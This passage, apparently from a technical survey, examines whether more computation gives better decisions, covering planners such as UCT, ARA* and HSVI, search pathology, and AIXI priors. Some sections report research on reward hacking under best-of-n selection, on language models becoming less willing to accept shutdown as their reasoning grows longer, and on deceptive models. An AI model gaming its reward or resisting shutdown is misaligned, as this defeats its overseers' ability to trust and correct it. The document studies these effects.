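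Coquelin and Munos attribute UCT's trouble to its score for a branch, the average plus the bonus, which isn't a true upper bound on the branch's value. They designed a safer version with a bonus that increases exponentially with the remaining depth. With high probability, its total loss over *n* simulations is at most about (1 + √2)ᴰ × √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. But this planner samples both sides of the tree almost equally for a time exponential in *D*, even if every path on one side has reward 0 and every path on the other has reward 1.

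### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved a guarantee with an explicit budget. Their planner needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The planner simulates each of *k* actions *C* times from the current state, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of *H*. It then works backwards like expectimax, averaging over its samples.

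On the two-button machine with *C* = 10 and *H* = 2, this takes 20 first presses and 400 second presses. Left is worth 7 points. If even one of the ten sampled lamps is green, right appears to be worth at least 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 points, so the planner chooses correctly. It errs only if all ten lamps are red, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

The number of possible states doesn't affect how much computation a planner needs. A planner would need a huge sample to learn the probability of each of a million outcomes, but it can estimate their average value from a much smaller sample if the values lie within a known range.

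For rewards of at most *R* in size and a discount factor γ, the planner's expected total is within ε of the best possible from every state if

$$H=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{\lambda}{V}\right\rceil,\qquad C=\frac{V^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2H\ln\frac{kHV^2}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{R}{\lambda}\right),$$

where *V* = *R*/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total and λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4. The running time is proportional to (*kC*)ᴴ.

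With two actions, *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires *H* = 79 and *C* of about 5 × 10¹⁰, so the running time is about 10⁸⁷². Kearns and colleagues reduce this to its square root, still about 10⁴³⁶, by taking fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors less important.

Some of this computation is unavoidable. Kearns and colleagues consider a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. A planner with only a simulator must search for that leaf, which takes a number of calls proportional to 2ᴴ. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, H is about 44, and 2⁴⁴ is about 2 × 10¹³.

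Sparse sampling is a contract algorithm, since the user has to choose ε before it starts. When the available time is unknown, Kearns and colleagues suggest rerunning it with smaller and smaller values of ε. If each run takes twice as long as the one before, the factor of four from contract scheduling applies.

### BRUE and its constants

UCT is designed to keep total loss low over all simulations. Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, object that simulated rewards are fictitious, so the agent loses nothing by simulating a bad action, and only its final recommendation matters. Simple regret is the expected loss from following that recommendation instead of taking the best action. For a single choice among actions with random payoffs, earlier research had shown that trying all actions equally often makes simple regret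 fall exponentially, while UCT's rule gives only a polynomial rate.

Uniform sampling alone fails when there are several steps, as on the two-button machine, where random second presses made right look worse than left. Feldman and Domshlak's planner BRUE (Best Recommendation with Uniform Exploration) therefore divides each simulation into two parts. It acts at random up to a switching point, then takes the actions that currently look best. It updates only its estimate for the last random action. Over successive simulations, the switching point moves from the end of the horizon to the beginning, then returns to the end.

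On the two-button machine, BRUE alternates between two kinds of simulation. In odd-numbered simulations, it makes both presses at random and updates its estimate for the second press. In even-numbered ones, it makes a random first press, follows it with the best second press known so far, and updates its estimate for the first press. Its estimate for pressing right therefore approaches the correct value of 13 points.

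After *n* simulations with horizon *H*, the expected simple regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n]\le H\,c\,e^{-c'n},\qquad c'=\frac{3\,d^{\,2H-2}\,p^{\,2H-1}}{2H\cdot16^{H-1}\,(H!)^2\,K^{2H}}.$$

*K* is the number of actions, *p* is the probability of the least likely outcome of any action, and *d* is the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions when one step remains. The constant *c* has a similar but longer formula.

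The exponential bound can shrink very slowly because *c′* can be tiny. For a problem with three steps, two actions, two equally likely outcomes for each action, rewards between 0 and 1, and *d* = 0.1, *c′* is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². The bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 3 × 10¹³ simulations, and halving it from there takes another 2.6 × 10¹¹. Exact expectimax solves the same problem by evaluating (2 × 2)³ = 64 branches.

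Feldman and Domshlak describe these constants as worst-case values. In their tests, which included a sailing problem, BRUE compared favourably with UCT. They also note that no exponential bound can hold with the same constants for all problems, even when there is only one decision. To calculate a sufficient budget from BRUE's rate, the user has to know *d*, but an agent normally discovers how close the best actions are only by solving the problem.

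### A shrinking factor in Anytime Repairing A*

Some planners calculate a bound on their own error as they run. One is Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*), which Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003) developed for robots. It searches for the shortest path through a known graph.

It builds on the classic search algorithm A*. For every node *s*, A* stores *g*(*s*), the cost of the lowest-cost path to it found so far, and *h*(*s*), an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. It repeatedly expands the node with the lowest *g* + *h*, meaning it examines the edges leading out of that node. Multiplying *h* by a factor *F* greater than 1 makes the search favour nodes that seem close to the goal. The search then usually finds a path much sooner, and that path's cost is at most *F* times the lowest possible.

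ARA* begins with a large *F*, finds a path, reduces *F* and searches again, reusing its earlier work. After each search it calculates the certificate

$$F'=\min\left(F,\ \frac{g(\text{goal})}{\min_s\,[\,g(s)+h(s)\,]}\right),$$

where the minimum covers all nodes that still need expanding. The cheapest path costs at least as much as the lowest *g* + *h* among these nodes, so the ratio limits how much the current path could be overpriced. (If the ratio is below 1, the path is already optimal.)

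For example, a robot has to get from S to G. One route goes from S to A at cost 5 and from A to G at cost 2. The other goes from S to B at cost 1, from B to C at cost 2, and from C to G at cost 2. The estimates *h* are 1 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

1. With *F* = 3, ARA* expands S. Node A scores 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 and B scores 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, so it expands A and finds a path with a cost of 7.
2. Node B is still waiting, with *g* + *h* = 1 + 3 = 4. The certificate is 7/4 = 1.75, so the path costs at most 75% more than the cheapest one.
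3. With *F* = 1.5, B scores 5.5, which is less than the 7 for the goal. ARA* expands B and then C, and finds the second route, with a cost of 5. It doesn't need to expand S or A again.
4. No remaining node has *g* + *h* below 5, so the certificate is 5/5 = 1 and the path is provably the cheapest.

The first path cost 40% more than the cheapest one, so the certificate of 1.75 was correct but loose. If the road from C to G had cost 5 instead of 2, the first path would have been the cheapest. Both versions give the same certificate after the first search because ARA* hasn't yet searched beyond B. In the second version, the next search improves the certificate without changing the path.

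Likhachev and colleagues tested ARA* on a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than 3 billion states. ARA* found a first path within a factor of 3 of the optimum in about 0.05 seconds. On a slightly easier version, ordinary A* took 5.3 minutes to find the optimal path, while ARA* took 5.5 minutes to reduce the factor from 3 to 1 in steps of 0.02. The certificates therefore added about 4% to the running time.

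On harder problems, the certificate can remain loose. When movements of different joints had different costs, ARA* could guarantee only a path within a factor of 3.92 of the optimal cost after 30 minutes. With 20 joints, the guaranteed factor after 90 seconds was 14.9. The paths may have been much closer to optimal than these bounds.

### Upper and lower bounds when the state is hidden

ARA* assumes that every action has a known result. Heuristic Search Value Iteration (HSVI), first published in 2004, handles random outcomes and states that the agent can't observe directly. The agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. For each belief, Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, calculate a lower bound and an upper bound on the best attainable value. If *b*₀ is the initial belief, π is the policy that HSVI returns when interrupted,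 and *J*^π is that policy's value, then

$$V^{*}(b_0)-J^{\pi}(b_0)\;\le\;\overline V(b_0)-\underline V(b_0).$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the two bounds, which HSVI can calculate at any time.

The two-button machine shows how the gap closes. Suppose the planner starts with an exact value of 7 points for left, but only with bounds of 0 and 20 on what a second press after right earns. The best attainable value is between 7 and 20, so pressing left loses at most 13 points. When the planner computes that the best press under green earns 20, the lower bound on right rises to ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10, while the upper bound stays at 20. The planner now recommends right, with a gap of 10. Once it computes that the best press under red earns 6, both bounds on right equal 13 and the gap is zero.

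The gap can exaggerate the uncertainty about what to do. Once the planner knew that right was worth at least 10 points, right was certain to beat left, even though the gap was still 10.

HSVI starts with a better upper bound than 20 by calculating how well the agent would do if it could see the hidden state, which is usually an easier problem. An agent that knew the lamp's colour in advance would earn 20 points under green and 7 under red, for an average of 13.5. The true value is 13, because the agent has to press right to see the colour.

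During its search, HSVI follows the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is bad, further search lowers its upper bound until another action's is higher. If the planner chose by the lower bound instead, it could get stuck on a worse action, because it might never search the better one enough to raise its lower bound. Choosing by the upper bound would also solve the corridor quickly. Until the planner reaches the end, continuing has an upper bound of 1, which is higher than the reward for any exit, so the planner keeps going.

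Smith and Simmons prove that HSVI narrows the gap between its upper and lower bounds to any chosen ε > 0 after finitely many updates. With 5 actions, 30 observations, a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial gap of 100, their worst-case formula allows about 10¹⁹⁸ updates before the gap is at most 1. They call this limit conservative, and HSVI was much faster in practice. On Tag, a problem with 870 states, it took 39 seconds to match the best result of an earlier planner, PBVI, which had needed about 50 hours. But on the larger problems, the two bounds had not met by the end of the run.

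Later planners have made this approach faster. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) reports speedups of up to a thousandfold from a better implementation of HSVI. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates the search on beliefs that the agent could reach by acting optimally. The planner has to approximate this set because the optimal policy is unknown at first.

HSVI's bounds depend on discounting to converge. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) shows that without discounting, an upper bound can stay too high however often the planner updates it. This happens when actions lead back to earlier beliefs, so that each belief's bound relies on another bound that is also too high. Periodically recalculating the upper bounds for the whole explored graph remedies this.

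All these certificates measure the distance to the best action in the planner's model. If that model wrongly has a lamp that is always red, the planner will recommend left with a gap of zero.

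## Does more computation always give a better decision?

Dean and Boddy assumed that further deliberation never makes an answer worse. A convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it only describes where an algorithm's choices end up. The choices can get worse for a long time before they converge.

### When improvement is guaranteed

An anytime algorithm never gets worse if it can measure the quality of every answer exactly and always returns the best one it has found. ARA* does both, since it can add up the cost of any path. So does Solomonoff's search, as long as the programmer's scoring program *M* really measures what the programmer wants. If *S_n* is the set of answers the algorithm has examined after *n* steps and *q*(*y*) is the quality of answer *y*, the algorithm returns an answer of quality

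$$\max_{y\in S_n} q(y).$$

The set *S_n* only grows, so this maximum can stay the same or rise but never fall.

The argument fails for most planners because they can only estimate the quality of an action. Suppose that pressing left always earns 5.5 points, while pressing right earns 10 points with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Right earns 6 points on average, so it is the better button. A planner is given the value of left and estimates the value of right by averaging its simulations. It recommends right if the estimate is above 5.5, and left otherwise.

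| Simulations of right | Right looks better if | Chance of recommending right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It earns 10 points | 60% |
| 2 | Both earn 10 points | 36% |
| 3 | At least two earn 10 points | 65% |
| 4 | At least three earn 10 points | 48% |
| 100 | At least 56 earn 10 points | 82% |

A planner with time for two simulations does worse than a planner with time for one, even though the estimates are correct on average and the chance of recommending right approaches 100% as the number of simulations grows. The cause is the rule that turns the results into a recommendation. The extra information isn't harmful in itself, because the planner could ignore the second result and keep its 60% chance.

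A planner that keeps the best answer so far can still choose badly, because it uses unreliable estimates to identify that answer. If it compares many answers, the one with the highest estimate is often one it has overrated.

### Game trees where looking further ahead hurts

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, uses an evaluation function to estimate how good each resulting position is, and treats the estimates as exact. It then works backwards by minimax, which assumes that the program will pick the highest-rated position on its own turns and the opponent will pick the lowest-rated one. In the late 1970s, Dana Nau found theoretical models in which searching deeper made decisions worse, an effect researchers call pathology.

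A small tree shows how this can happen. A program has to choose between a winning move and a losing move. Its evaluation function judges each position as won or lost and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the program evaluates only the two positions its moves lead to, and chooses at random when both look the same, it picks the winning move 90% of the time.

Now let the program look one move further, with two possible replies to each move:

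- After the winning move, both replies lead to won positions.
- After the losing move, one reply leads to a lost position. The other is a blunder by the opponent and leads to a won position.

The program now rates a move as winning only if both replies seem to leave it with a won position. The winning move gets this rating with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because an error about either reply prevents it. The losing move gets it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The program therefore picks the winning move with probability ½ × (1 + 0.81 − 0.09) = 86%, so looking further ahead has made it less accurate.

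Whether accuracy keeps falling depends on how similar neighbouring positions are. It keeps falling if there continues to be exactly one good move wherever a player has a real choice. But if every position after a move is won or lost in the same way as the move itself, the errors tend to cancel out.

| Moves ahead | One good move at every choice | All later positions alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
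| 2 | 86% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 97% |
| 4 | 77% | 96% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.7% |

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated the effect in a real game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each of which contains a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. The players take turns dividing the board in half and discarding one half until a single square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. The probability of 0.382 gives both players a reasonable chance of winning. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s.

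Nau also tested a variant, the incremental game, in which neighbouring positions resemble each other. It has the same moves, but every branch of the game tree has a random value of +1 or −1, and a square contains a 1 if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. Positions close together in the tree share most of their path, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions.

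The next table shows how often the program chose correctly with 14 moves left, in cases where one move wins and the other loses. Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game exactly and estimated those for the incremental game from 3,200 simulated games.

| Depth of search | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
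| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program does no better than chance when it looks 12 moves ahead but never errs when it looks 13 moves ahead. The search reaches the right answer in the limit, but a user who measured its accuracy only at depths 1 to 12 would conclude that it doesn't.

Counting 1s is a more accurate evaluation function near the end of the game. Used directly, it is right 60.1% of the time with 14 moves left and 94.7% of the time with three left. Deeper searches therefore make worse decisions even though they use more accurate evaluations, so a poor evaluation function does not seem to be the cause. Nau concluded that chess programs probably improve with deeper search partly because neighbouring positions are similar. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* describes this as the most common explanation.

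*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises the findings of *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010). Searching deeper worsened decisions most in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation function with few distinct values. Real games seldom met these conditions, but some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah did.

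The effect also occurs without an opponent. In an example from *Pathology in Single Agent Search*, searching two steps ahead instead of one raises the error rate from 0.461 to 0.486. The heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, the property that makes A* reliable. *Thinking Too Much* reports that the effect is a practical problem in pathfinding, where programs plan routes through a map. It also describes disagreement about the remedy. One study found that heuristics that never overestimate the cost prevent the effect, while another observed that pessimistic ones do.

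### UCT in unforgiving games

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether UCT is less vulnerable, since it averages the results of its simulations instead of applying minimax to them. They used artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the probability that a move other than a designated good one throws away a win. In a winning position, exactly one move keeps the win if the rate is 1, and every move keeps it if the rate is 0.

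At a critical rate of 1, UCT can provably get worse with more search, even if its evaluation function is perfect. Suppose each position has two moves, and one wins while the other loses. A program that evaluates only the two positions right after these moves chooses correctly. One level further down, 100% of the positions after the winning move are won, compared with 50% after the losing move. At the next level, the figures are 50% and 25%, and then 75% and 62.5%. The difference halves with each level, while the number of positions doubles. If UCT explores the tree evenly, its averages therefore come mostly from the deepest level, where the difference is smallest. After ten full levels, the averages for the two moves differ by only about 0.01, and the choice can depend on which positions UCT happens to have visited in the unfinished next level.

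The theorem requires a very large exploration constant, at least 330 for a search of 100 positions, but in experiments the effect appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of at most 50 moves for each setting and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search made UCT less accurate for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and evaluation function they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

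These results are compatible with UCT's convergence. With two moves per position, a 50-move game has about 10¹⁵ possible endings, so 100,000 iterations reach very few of them.

Chess has some of the same structure. Nguyen and Ramanujan used the program Stockfish to judge positions and found that 40–50% of the positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But they showed pathology only in artificial games and left open whether it also affects UCT in real games. UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game.

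A more common problem in chess may be that extra search brings no benefit for a long time. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied shallow traps, moves that let the opponent force a quick win. For example, a minimax search six moves deep is enough to identify a level-5 trap. In 200 grandmaster games, they found shallow traps in about 12% of the positions reached after 47 moves by both sides combined. In games where a program had chosen a third of the moves at random, the figure was as high as 15%.

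UCT barely distinguished the deeper traps from good moves. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, it scored one level-5 trap at −0.066 and its top-ranked move at −0.056, though the trap's true value was −1. Ramanujan and colleagues then started UCT inside the trap, so that every simulation had to examine it, and let it visit ten times as many positions as minimax needs to find the forced win, but its estimate for the trap stayed above −0.15. UCT quickly identified a level-3 trap, but it found level-7 traps in only some runs.

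The histograms of search depth suggest why. With a level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions beyond the depth of the forced win. Minimax checks every position up to that depth before it searches deeper. The comparison of values covers only four boards, one for each trap level, so it doesn't establish how often UCT would lose a game this way. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that traps help explain why UCT did so much better at Go than at chess, since such sudden losses are rare in Go.

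### Searching harder for a high score

The guarantee of improvement applies to the score the algorithm optimises. If that score only partly reflects quality, a longer search still finds answers with higher scores, but those answers may be worse.

Best-of-*n* sampling is a simple case. A language model writes *n* answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. (A reward model is a program trained to predict how good people would consider an answer.) Suppose that each answer belongs to one of three types:

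| Type of answer | Share of answers | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 39% | 8 | 8 |
| Impressive but wrong | 1% | 10 | 0 |

The reward model is right about 99% of answers. But best-of-*n* selects an impressive wrong answer whenever the sample contains one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If there isn't one, it selects a good answer if it can. The averages are as follows:

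| Number of answers *n* | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Quality is highest at *n* = 6. Beyond that, more computation mostly helps the search find the reward model's rare mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. The average score still approaches its maximum of 10, so the search itself is working.

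If the rare answers with a score of 10 were really worth 10, quality would keep rising with *n*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection by an imperfect score becomes stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The hacking threshold is the paper's term for the point where quality stops rising and starts to fall. In the example above, the threshold is *n* = 6, but a user who sees only the scores can't locate it.

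For large *n*, only the highest scores matter, so a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to the result. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to determine when best-of-*n* keeps improving and when it suffers from reward hacking. In its experiments on problems with checkable answers, best-of-*n* kept improving on some datasets and suffered from reward hacking on others. On the datasets with reward hacking, the paper's modified method beat ordinary best-of-*n* and needed much less computation.

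Answers with extreme scores are also more likely to be unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a reward model is a good guide while *n* is small, but a large *n* produces atypical answers that the reward model's training data covered poorly. The paper proposes a pessimistic selection method that doesn't require retraining the reward model. It also cites earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

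### Language models that reason for longer

Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often limit its length. Longer reasoning generally improves results in areas such as competition mathematics. But no theorem shows that these models converge on the best answer, so experiments with them test the common expectation that more thinking helps, not the theorems about planners.

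Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes answers worse. They tested nine models in two kinds of experiment. In the controlled experiments, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, such as 0, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the natural experiments, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning.

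One task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a text that also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer was always 2. In the controlled experiments, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the text contained probabilities and to about 80% when it contained code, while OpenAI's o3 stayed about as accurate with the probabilities and became more accurate with the code. In the natural experiments, when the text contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

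The models' written reasoning suggests that they tried to use all the information in the question, even the irrelevant parts. They also applied familiar solutions to questions that didn't need them. One question described the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. When the researchers added distractions that made the paradox harder to recognise, accuracy tended to rise, most of all for o3.

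Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress, which made them less accurate. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

Controlled and natural experiments can give different results. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 first improved as its reasoning budget grew in the controlled experiments, then got worse, then recovered. In the natural experiments, its longer answers were consistently less accurate. The natural experiments don't prove that the length caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more before it answers. The controlled experiments are better evidence of what happens when a user pays for more computation.

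Longer reasoning can also change how a model answers questions about its preferences. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As reasoning increased, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Trends on the other safety questions were mostly flat or noisy.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and the models remained accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) similarly reports that the benefit of longer reasoning levels off or becomes negative on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

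Training can change how reasoning length affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, accuracy fell sharply as reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version penalised for excessive reasoning peaked at 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens.

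### Do longer chains of reasoning produce more random errors?

A model that always gives the same wrong answer fails differently from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking each question at least 30 times and dividing the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers vary. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence".

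On programming tasks, a passed test counts as 1 and a failed test as 0. If a model's code passes a test in 20% of runs, the average squared error is 0.8, with 0.64 (0.8²) coming from bias and 0.16 from variance. Error-incoherence is then 0.16/0.8, or 20%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science, programming and safety tasks. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-median reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

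When the researchers raised the reasoning budget instead, accuracy on the science questions improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So a chain of reasoning that happens to be long is poor evidence of what a larger budget would do. For an algorithm family, the relevant experiment is the one that varies the budget, and its results favour more computation.

Averaging several answers helped more predictably. With o4-mini, the variance of the average fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to the maximum of 32, while the bias stayed the same. So averaging reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues add that an agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't return to an earlier state and try again.

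They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics dispute this step. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with almost no error can still have very high error-incoherence if most of that error is variance. On the programming measure, for example, if the model passes the test in 90% of runs instead of 20%, the error falls to 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so error-incoherence rises from 20% to 90%. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. It describes only the errors that remain, not how well the model pursues a goal the rest of the time.

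RobertM also objected that the paper ignores models that deliberately deceive their users. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that such a model would consistently produce an outcome its users don't want, so its failures would count as bias under the method. This reply holds only if the tests include situations where the deception affects the answer.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by reasoning length, doesn't establish the conclusion. The comparison within each question partly answers this objection by holding difficulty constant, but it can't show whether long reasoning causes inconsistency or is a symptom of it. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but objects that "incoherence" combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

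Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to that point, and as model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps. The experiment used one simple type of function, and the models learned by copying the optimiser's steps, so the result may not carry over to models that learn from rewards.

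## What does the agent at the limit maximise?

If a family of programs comes within any ε of AIXI, then a program in that family with a large enough budget earns nearly as much expected reward as AIXI under AIXI's prior. This prior is the set of weights AIXI gives to environments before it has any experience. The weights come from program lengths, which depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little, because it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no similar limit applies to the machine's effect on AIXI's behaviour.

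### A prior that enforces one policy

Take any computable policy, such as "always press left". Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves just as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent presses left. After the first press on the right, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, an outcome they call hell. They then define a new mixture,

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

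and prove that it still gives every environment in AIXI's class some positive weight. They call the prior behind it dogmatic.

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of 10 to 1. Suppose the two-button machine resets after each round, and the ordinary mixture correctly gives an expected score of 7 points a round for always pressing left and 13 for pressing right first. Under the new mixture, left is still worth 7, because both parts give it that value. Right is worth 13 only if ν is false, so its expected value is 13 × 1/11, or about 1.2 points, and AIXI presses left.

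Experience can't correct this. Both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts while the agent presses left, so the odds are still 10 to 1 after a million rounds. Planning further ahead doesn't help either, because the threatened loss is permanent.

In the general proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any action that departs from the policy has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above ε.

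Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If the enforced policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI averages 1/3 of a point per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. But an agent that counts only its next reward does learn to predict the sequence, because later punishment doesn't deter it.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal mixture. Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal at once. Its universal machine in effect flips a coin before each action to decide whether to swap the two buttons, so neither button can be better than the other. So if we know that a program approximates AIXI but not which universal machine is used, we can predict almost nothing about what the program will do.

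The problem extends beyond AIXI. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to environment classes that don't contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a modified copy that has much more prior weight and punishes any departure from the policy.

### Optimality that excludes nothing

One of the original arguments for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal for every universal prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too.

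For example, no policy beats "always press left" in this sense. Any policy that differs from it must press right after some history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses left next and 0 forever if it presses right. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't beat "always press left" everywhere. The same argument applies to every policy, however bad.

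AIXI also has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence score if the score and the agent use the same universal machine. The score is a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. But suppose AIXI presses left first, and the score uses a different machine that gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where pressing left first gives reward 0 forever and pressing right first gives reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that presses right first scores at least 0.999. For any ε > 0, there is a machine for which even doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum.

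A program can also approach AIXI's score without planning. Leike and Hutter point out that a lookup table of AIXI's first *k* actions comes arbitrarily close as *k* grows, because discounting reduces the weight of later rewards. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a table for ten cycles loses at most 1/1,024 of the maximum possible value. No general method can construct these tables, but each one is an ordinary finite program with no place to specify a utility function.

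### Can a better choice of machine solve this?

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine, which makes it hard to object that the machines in these proofs are contrived and that AIXI should use a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the probabilities he needed don't exist.

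A simpler test requires that the chosen machine and some trusted reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Dogmatic machines that enforce simple policies can still pass. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs at most about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to simulate the ordinary one, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. The number of bits the ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated the enforced policy is, and "always press left" is very simple. The test also does not specify how to choose the reference machine.

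For agents that are themselves part of a computation, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead uses the environment as the reference machine, which works if the environment can simulate any algorithm, including the agent. This gives an outside observer a principled way to measure the agent's complexity, but it doesn't give the agent a prior, because the agent would have to know its environment before learning anything.

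A comment in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests that there is no correct prior, and that developers should begin with a pure learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various actions. On the two-button machine, one forced press of the right button would refute ν. But a prior can attach the same threat to any action the operator hasn't tried, or to the first press of that button after the operator leaves. How well this works therefore depends on how long and varied the learning phase is.

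### Why unlimited computation doesn't ensure learning

Another reply is to judge an agent by how well it eventually does in its true environment μ. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the best attainable value and its own value goes to zero as it gains experience:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\to0.$$

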